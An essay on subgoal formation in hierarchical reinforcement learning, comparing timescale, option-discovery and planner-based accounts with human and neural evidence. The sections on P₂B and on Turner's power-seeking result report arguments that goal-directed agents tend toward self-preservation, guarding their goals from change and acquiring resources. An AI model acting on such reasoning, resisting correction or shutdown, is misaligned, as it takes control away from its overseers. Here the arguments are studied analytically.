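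### What the gap adds

The average length of the traveller's option depends on where she starts it. The table's second row is for the railway:

| Chance of crossing at the pass, per step | Steps if she starts in the field | Steps if she starts at the pass | Steps once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 113.2 | 111.0 | 111.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The options framework exactly describes both the case with rare crossings and the case with the railway. When crossings are rare, the starting place changes the option's duration by only about 2 per cent, so a planner can ignore it and use a single exit rate for the whole valley. With the railway, the option takes twice as long from the field as from the pass, so the planner has to record where it began.

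It also gives exact answers for the slow crossings. A traveller who arrives in the field of A and heads for the pass stays for 113.2 steps on average and earns 13.2. If she then works in B until she happens to cross back, she stays for an average of 1,011 steps and earns 2,733. Her total wages divided by her total time are 2.443 per step, the exact average reward. The metastate calculation gave 2.44, and its error shrinks as crossings become rarer.

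*Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions* (Hauskrecht, Meuleau et al., 2013; first presented in 1998) comes close to the idea of metastates. It divides the states into regions and treats any policy for a region as one action, which lasts until the agent leaves the region. The agent then makes decisions only at the borders, so the smaller problem needs only the states where an agent can enter a region. In our example these are the two fields, because a traveller always arrives in a field.

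This reduction is exact for the available policies, but its size depends on the number of entrances. If valley B had fifty entrances, the smaller problem would need fifty states for it. A metastate needs only one, because where the traveller entered B hardly matters by the time she leaves. The gap between the speeds therefore makes the slow level smaller. It also makes the slow level simpler, because a settled traveller's leaving time is memoryless and an ordinary MDP can describe it. The duration of an option that always takes exactly five steps is not memoryless.

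An agent that uses options needs more memory, because two options can specify different actions at the same place and the agent has to keep track of which one it is following. The traveller with the bare list doesn't need to, because the best plan for the valleys has one action for each place. Sutton and colleagues also let an agent reconsider at every step and drop an option as soon as another course has a higher value, which they prove never makes things worse. The agent is then no longer committed to the option, which weakens the reason to regard it as a single choice.

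The two accounts also differ in where the choices come from. Options usually come from a designer or a separate discovery method, and they can start and stop anywhere. Kosoy derives the choices from the environment, since slow crossings mark out the valleys and every way of settling in a valley becomes a choice. Her account therefore predicts that looking for slow crossings will find good subgoals. Several methods for discovering options look for something similar, so we can test the prediction against them.

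### Ordering variables by speed

*Discovering Hierarchy in Reinforcement Learning with HEXQ* (Hengst, 2002) describes an algorithm for problems where each state is a list of variables, such as a taxi's position and its passenger's location and destination. HEXQ arranges these variables in a hierarchy according to how often they change. The taxi's position changes at almost every step, so it goes at the bottom. The passenger's location and destination change only when the taxi picks her up or drops her off, so they go higher up.

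HEXQ then groups the positions into regions in which the taxi moves the same way wherever the passenger is. An exit is a state-action pair that may take the agent out of a region, such as picking up the passenger while at her corner. Each exit state becomes the goal of a sub-task. The passenger can be at any of four corners, so HEXQ finds four sub-tasks, one for driving to each corner, without anyone naming them in advance.

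Hengst's *Safe State Abstraction and Discounting in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives three conditions for this to work. The slow variable must keep a single value within each region. Regions that share a sub-task must have the same movements and rewards inside them. The agent must also be certain of reaching any exit state it aims for. Our two valleys fail the condition on rewards because their fields pay different wages. Where the conditions hold, one solution can be reused across many regions, much as Kosoy hoped to reuse one analysis across many forks of her tree.

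Each sub-task has only one exit state, so where the agent goes next is independent of how long it took to get out. A settled traveller has the same independence, but only because her starting point has stopped mattering. HEXQ has it from the first step, and the value of a state therefore splits into simple parts:

V(*s*) = V_inside(*s*) + D(*s*) · E

V_inside is the discounted reward before the exit, D is the discount for the time taken to reach it, and E is the value of leaving. Hengst illustrates this with two identical corridors of five cells, where each step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.9. At the far end of either corridor, V_inside is −3.44 and D is 0.656. E is 7.71 for one corridor and 20 for the other, so the far ends have values of 1.62 and 9.68. E is enough to represent everything beyond a corridor, as a slow value does for a valley, although getting out takes only five steps.

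Hengst tested HEXQ on a taxi that could earn money either by carrying passengers or by making local deliveries. He varied the pay for a delivery from −1 to 19 and compared HEXQ with an ordinary learner without a hierarchy. Both switched from passengers to deliveries when the pay reached about 10, so the hierarchy had not distorted the choice, though the experiment tested correctness, not speed.

His other test used a simulated two-legged robot that learned to walk, kick a ball and score. The robot had 384 combinations of leg position and direction, 861 positions relative to the ball, 400 ball positions and 21 actions. An ordinary learner would have had to store nearly three billion values, too many for a desktop computer of the time. HEXQ built three levels with 17 sub-tasks and solved the problem in seconds, using less than one ten-thousandth of the storage.

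The saving comes mostly from repetition, because the robot can walk the same way wherever the ball is. Ordering the variables by speed helped the algorithm find that repetition, but slowness alone would not have produced the saving. Hengst also had to add sub-tasks with no exit for cases where the best plan was to continue forever, such as running around the ball when that earned a reward. Working in valley B is similar. It is a good way to live there rather than a means of reaching something else, so it fits Kosoy's idea of settled behaviour better than the idea of a subgoal.

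The method can go wrong when a slow variable is irrelevant. Suppose the valleys contain a lamp that the traveller can't control and has no reason to care about, and it switches on or off by itself about once in a thousand steps. The lamp changes less often than anything else, so the method would put it at the top of the hierarchy. But any action at any place might coincide with a switch, so by Hengst's definition every action everywhere would be an exit.

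### Narrow places and slow directions

Many other methods represent the environment as a graph, with states as points and possible moves as links. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes several that look for bottlenecks, which are small groups of states that an agent must go through to reach a larger region. A doorway is the usual example. These methods then reward an option for reaching the bottleneck.

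Some of these methods don't measure time. Betweenness, for example, counts how many of the shortest routes between other states go through a given state. If we draw a link wherever a move is possible, the field and pass of A form a loop with the field and pass of B. All four places then have the same betweenness, so the pass doesn't stand out. It would stand out if each valley had thirty fields that all shared one pass, but only because every route out of the valley went through it, however quickly travellers crossed.

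Q-Cut, a method from 2002, takes the probabilities into account. It divides the states into two sets, with the start in one and the goal in the other, so that the total probability of moving between them is as small as possible. If the traveller starts in the field of A and her goal is the field of B, the crossing probabilities for both actions add up to 0.02 for a cut between the valleys and 0.5 for the next best cut. Q-Cut's subgoal is the far side of the cut, here the field of B. An option that aims for it takes her to the pass and keeps her there until she crosses, which is the same option we began with.

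Spectral methods use the eigenvectors of a matrix such as the graph Laplacian, which is built from the links between states. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the Laplacian's eigenvectors capture different timescales of diffusion, the spread of an aimlessly wandering agent's likely position. The successor representation, which records how often an agent can expect to visit each state from each starting point, has equivalent eigenvectors and is easier to learn from experience.

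For example, let the traveller choose her action at each step by tossing a coin. We can scale the slowest eigenvector of her successor representation, leaving aside the constant one, to have these entries:

| Field A | Pass A | Field B | Pass B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |

The entries are almost equal within each valley and have opposite signs in the two valleys, so this vector alone identifies the metastates. Marlos Machado and colleagues used such vectors to define options, called eigenoptions, by rewarding each move by how much it increases the entry. Going from the field to the pass in A gives a reward of 0.04, and crossing to B gives 1.96. The option therefore leads from A through the pass to B, and reversing the vector's signs gives an option for returning.

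This is good evidence that slowness can be used to locate a subgoal without anybody naming it. However, the method never uses the wages, so it offers the same two options whether B pays more than A, the same, or nothing. Slowness can provide a short list of candidates, but the traveller still needs the rewards to work out the values of the metastates and decide whether either option is worth taking.

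A short list is most useful to an agent that will face many tasks in the same world. Klissarov and colleagues report that options from Laplacian eigenvectors helped agents when the goal moved regularly, and in more complex settings when the layout changed too. Eigenoptions can also greatly reduce the number of decisions an agent needs to get from one random state to another. But the overview says researchers generally don't understand how targeting bottlenecks helps agents earn more reward or plan faster. A notable exception, it says, is the mathematical support for a link between bottlenecks and efficient learning across tasks.

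Klissarov and colleagues also describe attempts to include rewards in the representation itself. In work from 2025, agents using options based on such a representation explored differently when parts of the environment carried penalties. Researchers can now approximate the eigenvectors with neural networks, and have applied these methods beyond small grids to Atari games, three-dimensional navigation and the control of simulated bodies. Progress beyond small grids has been slower for methods that also count visits to states or account for rewards.

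Evans and Şimşek's 2023 work comes closest to Kosoy's tree. They group densely linked states into clusters and repeat the process to form several levels, each of which works at a different timescale. But these levels aren't necessarily slow in the sense Kosoy needs. In the four rooms, an agent that wanders may take a long time to find a door, while one that follows a hallway option leaves almost at once, without settling into a pattern.

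Successful discovery methods give Kosoy's account only limited support, because most of them look for states that are hard to reach by undirected movement, whereas her account requires exits that stay slow under any policy the agent might choose. Their results suggest that the structure of an environment is a good guide to useful subgoals, but her mathematics doesn't apply to many of those subgoals.

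### Subgoals without slow crossings

Skill chaining starts from the final goal and works backwards. The agent learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby, then one that reaches the places where the first option can start, and continues until it has an option that can start from its own starting point. In the valleys example, this would make the pass a subgoal for a traveller who wanted to be in B, however quick the crossing. The method finds only steps towards a goal that someone has already specified, and the agent needs some other way to reach that goal the first time.

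Another family of methods rewards an agent for control over its environment. Empowerment measures how much information the agent's choice of actions can provide about the state it will reach, so it is high where the agent can reliably bring about many different outcomes. A well-known method trains a set of skills to visit states different enough that a second network can identify the skill from them. Klissarov and colleagues note that the resulting skills tend to cover only a small area.

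The valleys show how this could happen. From the field, the traveller's choice of action can raise her chance of being at the pass one step later from 0.05 to 0.45, but it can't affect which valley she is in after that step. Over a hundred steps, she has about a 59 per cent chance of leaving A if she always heads for the pass, and about a 9 per cent chance if she works. A method that looks one step ahead would therefore find skills for moving around the valley but miss the crossing. The method needs a horizon long enough for slow changes to show, even though it doesn't explicitly use their speed.

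Novelty methods reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely or never visited. They could send a traveller over the pass before she had heard of the wages in B, but they would give her no reason to prefer either valley once she knew both. Some researchers combine novelty with the Laplacian approach. In work from 2025, adding counts of past visits to the Laplacian produced options that were better at exploring small environments and at handling moves that are easier in one direction than the other.

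Reward-based methods learn subgoals and behaviour together. In feudal methods, a manager sets goals and a worker earns rewards for reaching them. In many of these systems, the manager acts only once every fixed number of steps, so the slow timescale comes from the designer rather than the environment. Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026) let this interval vary in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*. Their high level picks a subgoal from a learned set and gives it a budget, and the low level acts until it completes the subgoal or uses up the budget.

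Wang and colleagues train a single model to predict both the effect of one small step and the outcome of a whole subgoal. The model learns to represent two states as further apart when a subgoal takes longer to get from one to the other. Their system outperformed strong earlier methods at choosing whom to target in a social network and planning routes over several days, among other tasks. So an agent can learn to plan across several timescales without being told how long each subgoal takes, but the training doesn't require the environment to contain processes that run at widely different speeds.

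To keep planning simple, Wang and colleagues discount future value once per decision, however many steps the decision takes. They acknowledge that this changes the agent's preferences about time, and in the valleys it would reverse the best plan. With wages discounted at γ = 0.99, working in A brings the traveller 82 before she leaves, while heading for the pass brings 7. If she discounted what followed by the same amount in both cases, she would work. If she counted the actual delay, she would head for the pass, which is worth about 126 in total, against 105 for working. Wang and colleagues' own tasks limit the resources an agent can use, which penalises long subgoals in a way our example does not.

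The option-critic, introduced in 2017, relies most on reward. It adjusts the policies and stopping rules of a fixed number of options to increase the reward from the environment, and nobody specifies a subgoal. In some experiments the learned options came to stop at bottlenecks, although the method was not designed to look for them, which is consistent with the idea that such places matter.

But the options often shrink to single steps, or one option takes over the whole task. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the option-critic attribute this to single actions being enough to solve any MDP. Reward alone therefore gives an agent no reason to keep its options long. Researchers prevent the collapse by adding a penalty for switching, called a deliberation cost, which makes the options last longer even in an environment where nothing is slow.

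## The view that subgoals are made by the planner

A penalty for switching makes options last because of a fact about the agent, not the world. Several writers trace subgoals in general to similar facts about how an agent plans.

The two valleys show why this is plausible. Suppose the traveller in valley A plans by simulating the steps ahead, and replans at every step. If she can look a hundred steps ahead, she finds that the higher wages in B would make up for the wait at the pass, so she goes to the pass. If she can look only fifty steps ahead, she keeps working in A. Her choice changes at about sixty steps. A high discount rate would also keep her working, but a discount rate is part of what she wants, and here only her foresight changes.

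### Passing the problem to a better-placed planner

*P₂B: Plan to P₂B Better* (Kumar and Kokotajlo, 2021) defines planning as using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, then taking the actions with good predicted consequences. When a planner can't see an obvious way to reach its final goal, it can "pass the buck" to another planner, usually its own future self, after putting that planner in a better position. The paper's example is someone who looks up from her phone as she walks through a building. A moment later she will have to decide where to put her hand, and by then she will know where the door handle is.

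They argue that the familiar instrumental goals all follow this pattern. Self-preservation keeps a planner with the right goal in existence, and guarding the goal against change keeps the planner working towards it. Resources give the planner more actions to choose from, and better reasoning helps it choose among them. Almost any final goal takes some planning, so agents with very different final goals have reason to improve their planning. P₂B is a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better".

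A planner that only improved its position would never reach its goal, so Kumar and Kokotajlo add that it should take a direct route there whenever it sees one. This rule covers Gallow's machine, which has no reason to acquire better technology before fetching the milk.

They concede that their claim is close to true by definition, because a "better" planner can simply be one that is closer to the goal, but they defend it as a useful framing. One reader replied that the order could just as well be reversed, because better planning lets an agent use resources it couldn't use before, so we could say that planning serves resource acquisition.

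In the optimality equation for an MDP, the relative value of the next state represents everything the agent leaves for its later self to do. But this term appears for every action, including each footstep on the way to the pass. The account therefore explains why the traveller moves towards the pass, but not why her subgoal is the pass rather than her twentieth footstep.

### Means that leave room for other means

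*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes someone whose only wish is to bake a chocolate cake. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, he doesn't mind. But if it melts while he is out buying cocoa powder for the cake, he minds very much, because he still needs the oven. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an instrumental goal comes with implicit constraints against making the agent's other subgoals much harder, and that a final goal has no such constraints.

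The constraints become broader in a restaurant, where several chefs share a final goal and nobody knows what tomorrow's customers will order. A chef who bakes a cake there should leave clean plates and counter space for the others, and put the eggs back where they will look.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage an agent can do if it mistakes an instrumental goal for a final one. Their MDP has three states. The agent waits in the first state, passes through the second for a reward of −1, collects a large reward in the third, and returns to the first. Suppose it has a 0.01 chance of leaving the first state at each step and the large reward is 100. The best plan then averages about 0.97 per step. If somebody mistakenly scores the second state at 5 instead of −1, an agent that stays there forever appears to average 5 per step,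 while one that moves on appears to average about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means with ends has this result in their MDP if the reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

The timescale account can derive some of Wentworth and Lorell's constraints. Suppose the traveller could use explosives in the field in valley B. This would raise her wage from 3 to 3.5 but add a 0.01 chance per step of a landslide that swept her into valley A. Because B is worth 260 more than A, the risk lowers her expected value by 2.6 per step, which outweighs the 0.5 gain in wages, so she doesn't use them. A labourer who cared only about the day's wage would. The same reasoning gives a reason to protect the oven, which would take a long time to replace, but no special reason to protect the milk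 if the baker can buy more in five minutes.

A reader of the post suggested that an agent with too many decisions to optimise together could set internal prices for resources such as iron ore and robot time, and charge each part of itself for what it used. The difference of 260 works like such a price, and a price can allow things that a strict constraint would forbid. Another reader gave the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation. The other chefs can't pursue their subgoals for several weeks, but the closure may still be good for the restaurant.

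Conflict is a harder case, because a police force or an army often has the subgoal of obstructing someone else's plans. The constraints also protect only subgoals that serve the same final goal. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be happy to ruin a taxi driver in another city. They hope that an AI could avoid harming people with other goals by not interfering with whatever nearly all goals require, but they haven't yet worked this out formally.

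In February 2026, a contributor to LessWrong proposed that the real difference is between managed and unmanaged agency. In the contributor's example, a process in someone's mind wants caffeine, settles on coffee, and starts a subprocess to get some. The coffee machine turns out to be broken, so the parent process decides on tea. If it manages the subprocess closely, the search for coffee stops. An unmanaged subprocess would keep planning a trip to the coffee shop and might interfere with making the tea. Goals can fall anywhere between these extremes. Close management that blocks a few bad plans also tends to block many good ones.

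This helps with the case of the traveller's guide, who sees only the totals in his table. If the traveller revises the table whenever the wages change, she manages him and the pass remains a means. The slow values determine what the table should contain, but not whether anyone keeps it up to date. Some readers objected that a human mind has no such parents and children, only one planner that switches between goals. That would weaken the proposal as psychology, but a single planner still has to give up the goal of getting coffee when it decides on tea.

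### Bratman's partial plans

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an earlier version of the planner view in the 1980s. He argued that intentions, unlike desires, settle what to do. A person can want two incompatible things but can't rationally intend both. *Intention beyond desire* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) explains that intentions let people with limited time rely on earlier deliberation instead of starting from scratch at every moment, and that intentions make a person more predictable to others and to her future self.

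People usually commit to partial plans. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who has decided to fly to Paris for the next Olympics but has no plan for next week. She will need a ticket and somewhere to stay, and these become subgoals because her plan has gaps. An intention also affects a person's other plans. In an example from *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022), deciding to walk to the bakery makes it easier to stop at the shop next door, but limits the shopper to what she can carry home.

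Bratman's theory can explain why the subgoal is the pass and not a footstep. Suppose an agent has to find a sequence of twenty moves, with two choices at each move. It would have 1,048,576 sequences to check. If it first commits to a position to reach after ten moves, it has to check only 1,024 sequences to get there and another 1,024 to continue to the goal. This saves computation even if everything in the world changes at the same speed. If the agent committed to every footstep, later planning would have nothing left to decide. But a halfway position helps only if the agent can reach the goal from it, and Bratman's theory doesn't explain how to find one.

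*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a conference abstract from 2026, criticises Bratman from the standpoint of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from the outcomes of their choices. It disputes his claims that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and turns a person's attention from ends to means. The abstract defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. Such a simulation already includes the means, so the agent selects means and ends together. For example, a person decides to get a drink and how to move her arm in the same process, and options allow her to simulate both large and small actions.

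The evidence comes from experiments in which a person's first choice affects which options they are likely to have at a second stage. People's first choices reflect both these probabilities and the rewards available at the second stage.

The critique is right that we can't fully evaluate an end without considering the means. When B offers only slightly more than A, the wait at the pass outweighs the benefit of moving, so the traveller can't settle on B before considering how to get there.

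But the critique doesn't show that people manage without commitments. A two-stage simulation is easy to repeat, while Bratman was concerned with people who don't have the resources to reconsider a long plan at every step. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) finds a similar trade-off in language-model agents, since planning can improve their decisions but also uses computation and makes their behaviour more variable. In navigation games, Cheng and colleagues found that people stuck to a chosen destination when a reward-maximising MDP agent would have switched. So people may well choose means and ends together and then keep to that choice for a while.

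### A key, a contract and a button

These theories all allow for subgoals in a world with only one speed. To test the timescale account against such cases, we need a way to identify instrumental goals without mentioning speed. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) provides one. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. A robot that fetches coffee intends to acquire the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive anyway.

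Suppose a woman leaves a locked room by taking a key from a hook in one step and opening the door in the next. If someone were certain to hand her the key, she would not take it from the hook, so getting the key is an instrumental goal. But nothing settles before anything else changes. Her three situations are having no key, holding the key and being outside. If she follows her plan and then stays outside, the transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0. None is just below 1, so there is no slow level.

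A defender of the timescale account might reply that owning a key is a slow variable because people keep keys for years. But we can suppose that this woman uses the key once and leaves it in the door. The defender might also divide each step into thousands of tiny muscle movements, so that reaching for the hook is slow by comparison. This would create a fast level inside the reach, but would not explain why she reaches for the key. She also picks it up as soon as her hand arrives, without settling into a pattern first. And if we could always find a gap in timescales by choosing smaller steps, the account would no longer rule anything out.

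The only successful reply is to concede that the timescale account does not explain the woman's goal of having the key. The account then covers only some instrumental goals, which is a real loss if we wanted to know where instrumental goals come from in general. The planner view does explain this goal, because the woman's later self can open the door only if she has the key.

In the second case, an agent in the field of A offers the traveller a contract for a job in B. If she signs, she loses that step's wage and starts her next step in the field of B. This single act changes the slow variable immediately, without any settled pattern of behaviour.

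If the offer is always open, A stops being a metastate. She signs whenever she arrives, and her average reward rises from 2.44 to 2.70. Landing in A reduces her total reward by only about 2.7, instead of 260. Kosoy's tree no longer fits this world, because a move between its main branches can take one step.

If the agent makes the offer only once, the timescale account does much better. Signing is worth about 260 more to the traveller than setting out for the pass, and the difference in slow value gives almost exactly this figure. The same should hold if offers come about once in a thousand steps. Each signature still takes effect immediately, but the calculation requires only that she rarely move between the valleys, not that each act have a small chance of moving her.

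This reply succeeds, but it requires a change to Kosoy's proposal. Signing is not a quasi-stationary distribution, so the slow level needs a second kind of action, such as the exits in Hengst's HEXQ, which include picking up a passenger. With exits added, the slow level can explain why signing is worthwhile, but it still can't explain why the traveller looks for a pen first. This is the same problem as in the case of the key.

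Supporters of the planner view would arrange the same plan by level of detail. A reader of *On Goal-Models* described wanting to see his family, which leads him to decide to go to Chicago, then book a flight, then make the small movements that booking requires. The booking is quick, though it serves a plan that takes much longer. He added that trouble at a lower level can make him reconsider a higher one.

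In the third case, a woman presses a switch to turn on a lamp so that she can read for the evening. The lamp looks like a slow variable because it stays on for hours, but it is slow only because she chooses to leave it on, as with someone who stays in one of two open rooms to finish a book. Unlike the traveller with her new job, she could undo the change at any moment. If she pressed the switch at every step, the room would alternate between light and dark.

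We can't save the account by considering only sensible ways of using a lamp. That reply is circular, because we can't say which ways are sensible without knowing that she wants to read. If the button did something she couldn't undo for a long time, such as starting a long machine cycle, the reply to the contract example would work for it too.

### A policy stored as a table

Alex Turner, who co-wrote *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, raised the opposite difficulty in a comment on *P₂B*. We can store an optimal policy as a table that lists an action for every state. The table does no planning, so it has no planning to improve. But optimal policies still tend to keep an agent alive and lead it to other instrumentally useful states. Our traveller with the bare list is a small example.

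Another reader answered that the table counts as a planner because Kumar and Kokotajlo define planning broadly enough to include anything that acts like a planner. Their definition does include agents that rely entirely on rules of thumb, provided that the results resemble planning. But if acting like a planner is enough to be one, then calling an agent a planner only redescribes its behaviour and can't explain why it acts as if it had subgoals.

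*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022), which Kumar also co-wrote, suggests a better reply. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose somebody altered a heater so that it cooled the room. A thermostat already on the wall would go on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. So the thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. Kenton and colleagues treat a trained policy the same way if it no longer learns.

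If a landslide moved the crossing from the pass to the field, the traveller's list would still direct her to the pass, but whoever compiled it would now write "work" instead. Ward and colleagues' test, applied to behaviour, gives a similar answer, because it checks whether an agent changes its policy when somebody guarantees the outcome in advance, and a fixed list never changes. So the planning that Turner couldn't find in the table may have happened before anyone wrote the table.

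A good table can arise without planning. If the traveller tossed a coin for each of her four entries, she would produce the best plan one time in sixteen. But with a thousand places, the chance would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so we can safely assume that some process selected the entries of any large table that works well.

Such a table may even contain a model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to recover the probabilities of an environment from the policy of an agent that can pursue many goals, each with several subgoals. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent learns to handle longer goals, and almost nothing can be recovered if the agent cares only about the next step. The traveller's list is far from a general policy because it was made for one set of wages. We can't even tell from it how much more B is worth than A, because a wide range of values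 gives the same list.

However, the process that fills a table doesn't have to plan in Kumar and Kokotajlo's original sense. Trial and error can fill one without a model of the world, by repeating actions that have led to more reward. Natural selection can too, if travellers with poor lists leave fewer descendants. Turner's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that every subgoal comes from a planner that predicts consequences. The reply supports only the wider claim that some process selected the behaviour for its results.

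That wider claim does not explain why the process selected the pass. A planner who knew the probabilities and a learner who had only wandered for a million steps could both adopt "head for the pass" in valley A, because both would be responding to the same passes and wages.

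## Whether agents represent their subgoals

Unlike the planner view, Kosoy's timescale account holds that an agent can behave as if it had a subgoal without representing that subgoal. Finding a stored subgoal in one agent doesn't refute this, because the claim is that agents don't need to store subgoals, not that they never do. The account would be seriously weakened if every agent that coped well with a large environment turned out to store and consult its subgoals. The traveller with the bare list would then show only that agents can do without stored subgoals in tiny examples.

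The planner view makes a firmer prediction. A planner that saves work by committing to an intermediate point has to store that point while it works out the rest of the plan. We should be able to find the stored point, and changing it should redirect the agent. An agent that found new routes when old ones closed, but stored no such point, would count against the view. The planner view also implies that subgoals depend on how much work planning takes, even in a world with only one timescale.

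### How people break up a task

Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, asked which subgoals are best for someone who faces many tasks in the same place. They gave a simulated learner ready-made routines for reaching the doorways between rooms, and it found the shortest route to a reward much sooner than a learner that had only single moves. With routines for walking into corners, the learner was slower than with no routines. In their theory, the best routines make the solutions to all the tasks easiest to find by trial and error. The same routines also give those solutions the shortest description.

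Solway and colleagues ran four experiments, the first with forty participants, in which students learned networks of linked locations and chose actions in them. The best way to divide up these networks is at the bottlenecks between clusters of locations. The results suggest that people discover the best subgoals without being told them.

Almost every theory picks out bottlenecks, so such networks can't tell the theories apart. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, used 30 varied networks of eight locations, many without an obvious bottleneck. They proposed that people choose subgoals to save planning time. The value of planning from location *s* to goal *g* is

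V(*s*) = max over *z* of [ R(*s*, *z*) + V(*z*) ]

where *z* is either a subgoal or *g* itself, V(*g*) is zero, and R(*s*, *z*) is minus the expected length of the route from *s* to *z*, minus the expected time spent searching for it. The best set of subgoals has the highest V on average over all starting points and goals.

Whether a halfway point saves time depends on how the planner searches. It shortens the search for a planner that checks all the short routes before the longer ones, but can lengthen it for one that simulates random moves, because those moves might have reached the goal without passing through the halfway point. So two agents in the same world can need different subgoals, as the planner view implies.

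Correa and colleagues analysed the answers of 806 people. Each person made 30 longer trips through one network, seeing only the links from their current location. They then said which location they would use as a subgoal on each of ten trips. The table compares how well several measures predicted the answers when the question used the word "subgoal". The scores are likelihood-ratio statistics, which measure the improvement over assuming that people chose at random.

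| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Betweenness | 5,598 |
| Planning cost, trying short routes first and starting again for longer ones | 5,183 |
| Planning cost, searching outwards from the start | 4,413 |
| Solway and colleagues' theory | 3,930 |
| How often the person had visited the location | 3,223 |
| Q-Cut | 1,504 |
| Planning cost, wandering at random | 687 |

Planning cost did well if we assume a sensible search method. Betweenness did slightly better, and Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut, because calculating the exact best subgoals takes more work than solving the task.

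The version of Q-Cut used here, which is based on eigenvectors, comes closest to looking for slow crossings, but it did badly. Its average coefficient was slightly negative, so people tended to avoid the locations it favoured. This doesn't refute Kosoy, because these networks have no slow level. Every move succeeds at the first attempt, and someone who knows the map can leave any group of locations almost at once. But people still named subgoals readily. Like the woman who needs a key, they had subgoals that the timescale account doesn't cover.

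The experiment is better evidence about which subgoals people name than about whether they use them. Some participants had earlier made the same trip, taking one of several routes tied for shortest. Their route passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 70.5 per cent if they had chosen among the shortest routes at random. The instructions had also told participants that setting subgoals might help.

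Models can also acquire the same preference by learning to predict shortest routes. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks to do this, using the 30 networks of locations from Correa and colleagues and 50 larger ones. One type of model got 80 per cent of unfamiliar routes entirely right, and another got 98 per cent. Where several routes were equally short, the models favoured those with high betweenness, although their training had shown every shortest route for a given trip equally often. Models trained on random routes, or on routes that visit every location once, showed no such preference.

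These models do not calculate betweenness or planning cost when they choose a route. The preference comes from practice, because some locations lie on the solutions to many different problems. The effect was small, and the models had far more practice than Correa and colleagues' participants. Still, the result means that a person's choice of subgoals can match the predictions of a planning theory even if she never weighs the cost of planning.

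### Signals in the brain

Brain recordings offer more direct evidence. *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway et al., 2011) used a video game in which players drove a truck to a package and then to a house. Sometimes the package jumped to a new place before the truck arrived. In the crucial cases, the jump put the package further from the truck but left the total distance to the house unchanged. A player who cared only about the delivery lost nothing, but the jump was a setback if some part of the player treated reaching the package as a reward in itself.

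In nine players, electrical activity at the scalp dipped after these jumps, compared with jumps that changed neither distance. The dip resembled the usual response to an outcome worse than expected. In 30 other players, studied in a brain scanner, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex rose with the extra distance to the package. In 14 more players, the right nucleus accumbens, but not the left, responded when jumps brought the package closer without shortening the trip. This region often responds to better-than-expected rewards.

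To check whether the players simply enjoyed collecting packages, Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues let 22 people choose between two packages. The participants strongly preferred the one with the shorter total trip, and the distance to the package had no appreciable effect.

The players' choices followed the whole plan, but their brains also registered progress towards the package. This combination fits the traveller whose guide treats the transition bonus as an ordinary reward, since her choices also follow the whole plan. The subgoal therefore seems to have its own value at a lower level. This does not require a gap between timescales, because the truck reached the package and the house at much the same pace.

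In *The representation and valuation of subgoals in the human brain* (2025), Grossman and colleagues scanned 29 people performing a task that required several subgoals in sequence. They could decode the current subgoal from activity in the insula and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex while people were deciding, and the pattern persisted over time, as a stored commitment should. In *When breaking down helps you move forward* (2026), Liang and Klein-Flügge describe the results as revealing "candidate" computations for planning.

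In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues (2016) found that people planned journeys by line and change of line as well as by station. Activity in two frontal regions rose with the effort of representing the plan in terms of lines, which again suggests a role for planning effort.

All of these studies recorded activity without changing it, so they leave open whether people's decisions depend on these patterns.

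### Networks that nobody gave a planner

Researchers can change the pattern of activity in an artificial network and see what happens. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto marked squares. The networks learn by trial and error, without a built-in planner or model of the game. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that one well-known design solves 4.7 per cent more puzzles if it receives the opening position ten times before it has to move. An agent that only followed a stored list of instructions would gain nothing from this extra time.

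*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) uses linear probes, simple models that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity, to read off, square by square, the directions in which the player and the boxes will move. It tests whether the network uses this information by editing the activity to change a probe's reading, then counting how often the network's action changes to match. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests for planning with similar interventions and investigates whether the representations emerge during training together with behaviour that looks like planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traces the plan to particular parts of the network, many of which directly represent a tendency to move in a given direction, either soon or later.

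So trial and error can produce a network that represents its future moves, even if nobody required it to plan. This supports the planner view, because it suggests that the process that fills a table may also build a planner. But a direction for each square is closer to a list of steps than to a subgoal such as "pass". These probes test for a route, and they would find one whether or not the network had first chosen a place along it to reach.

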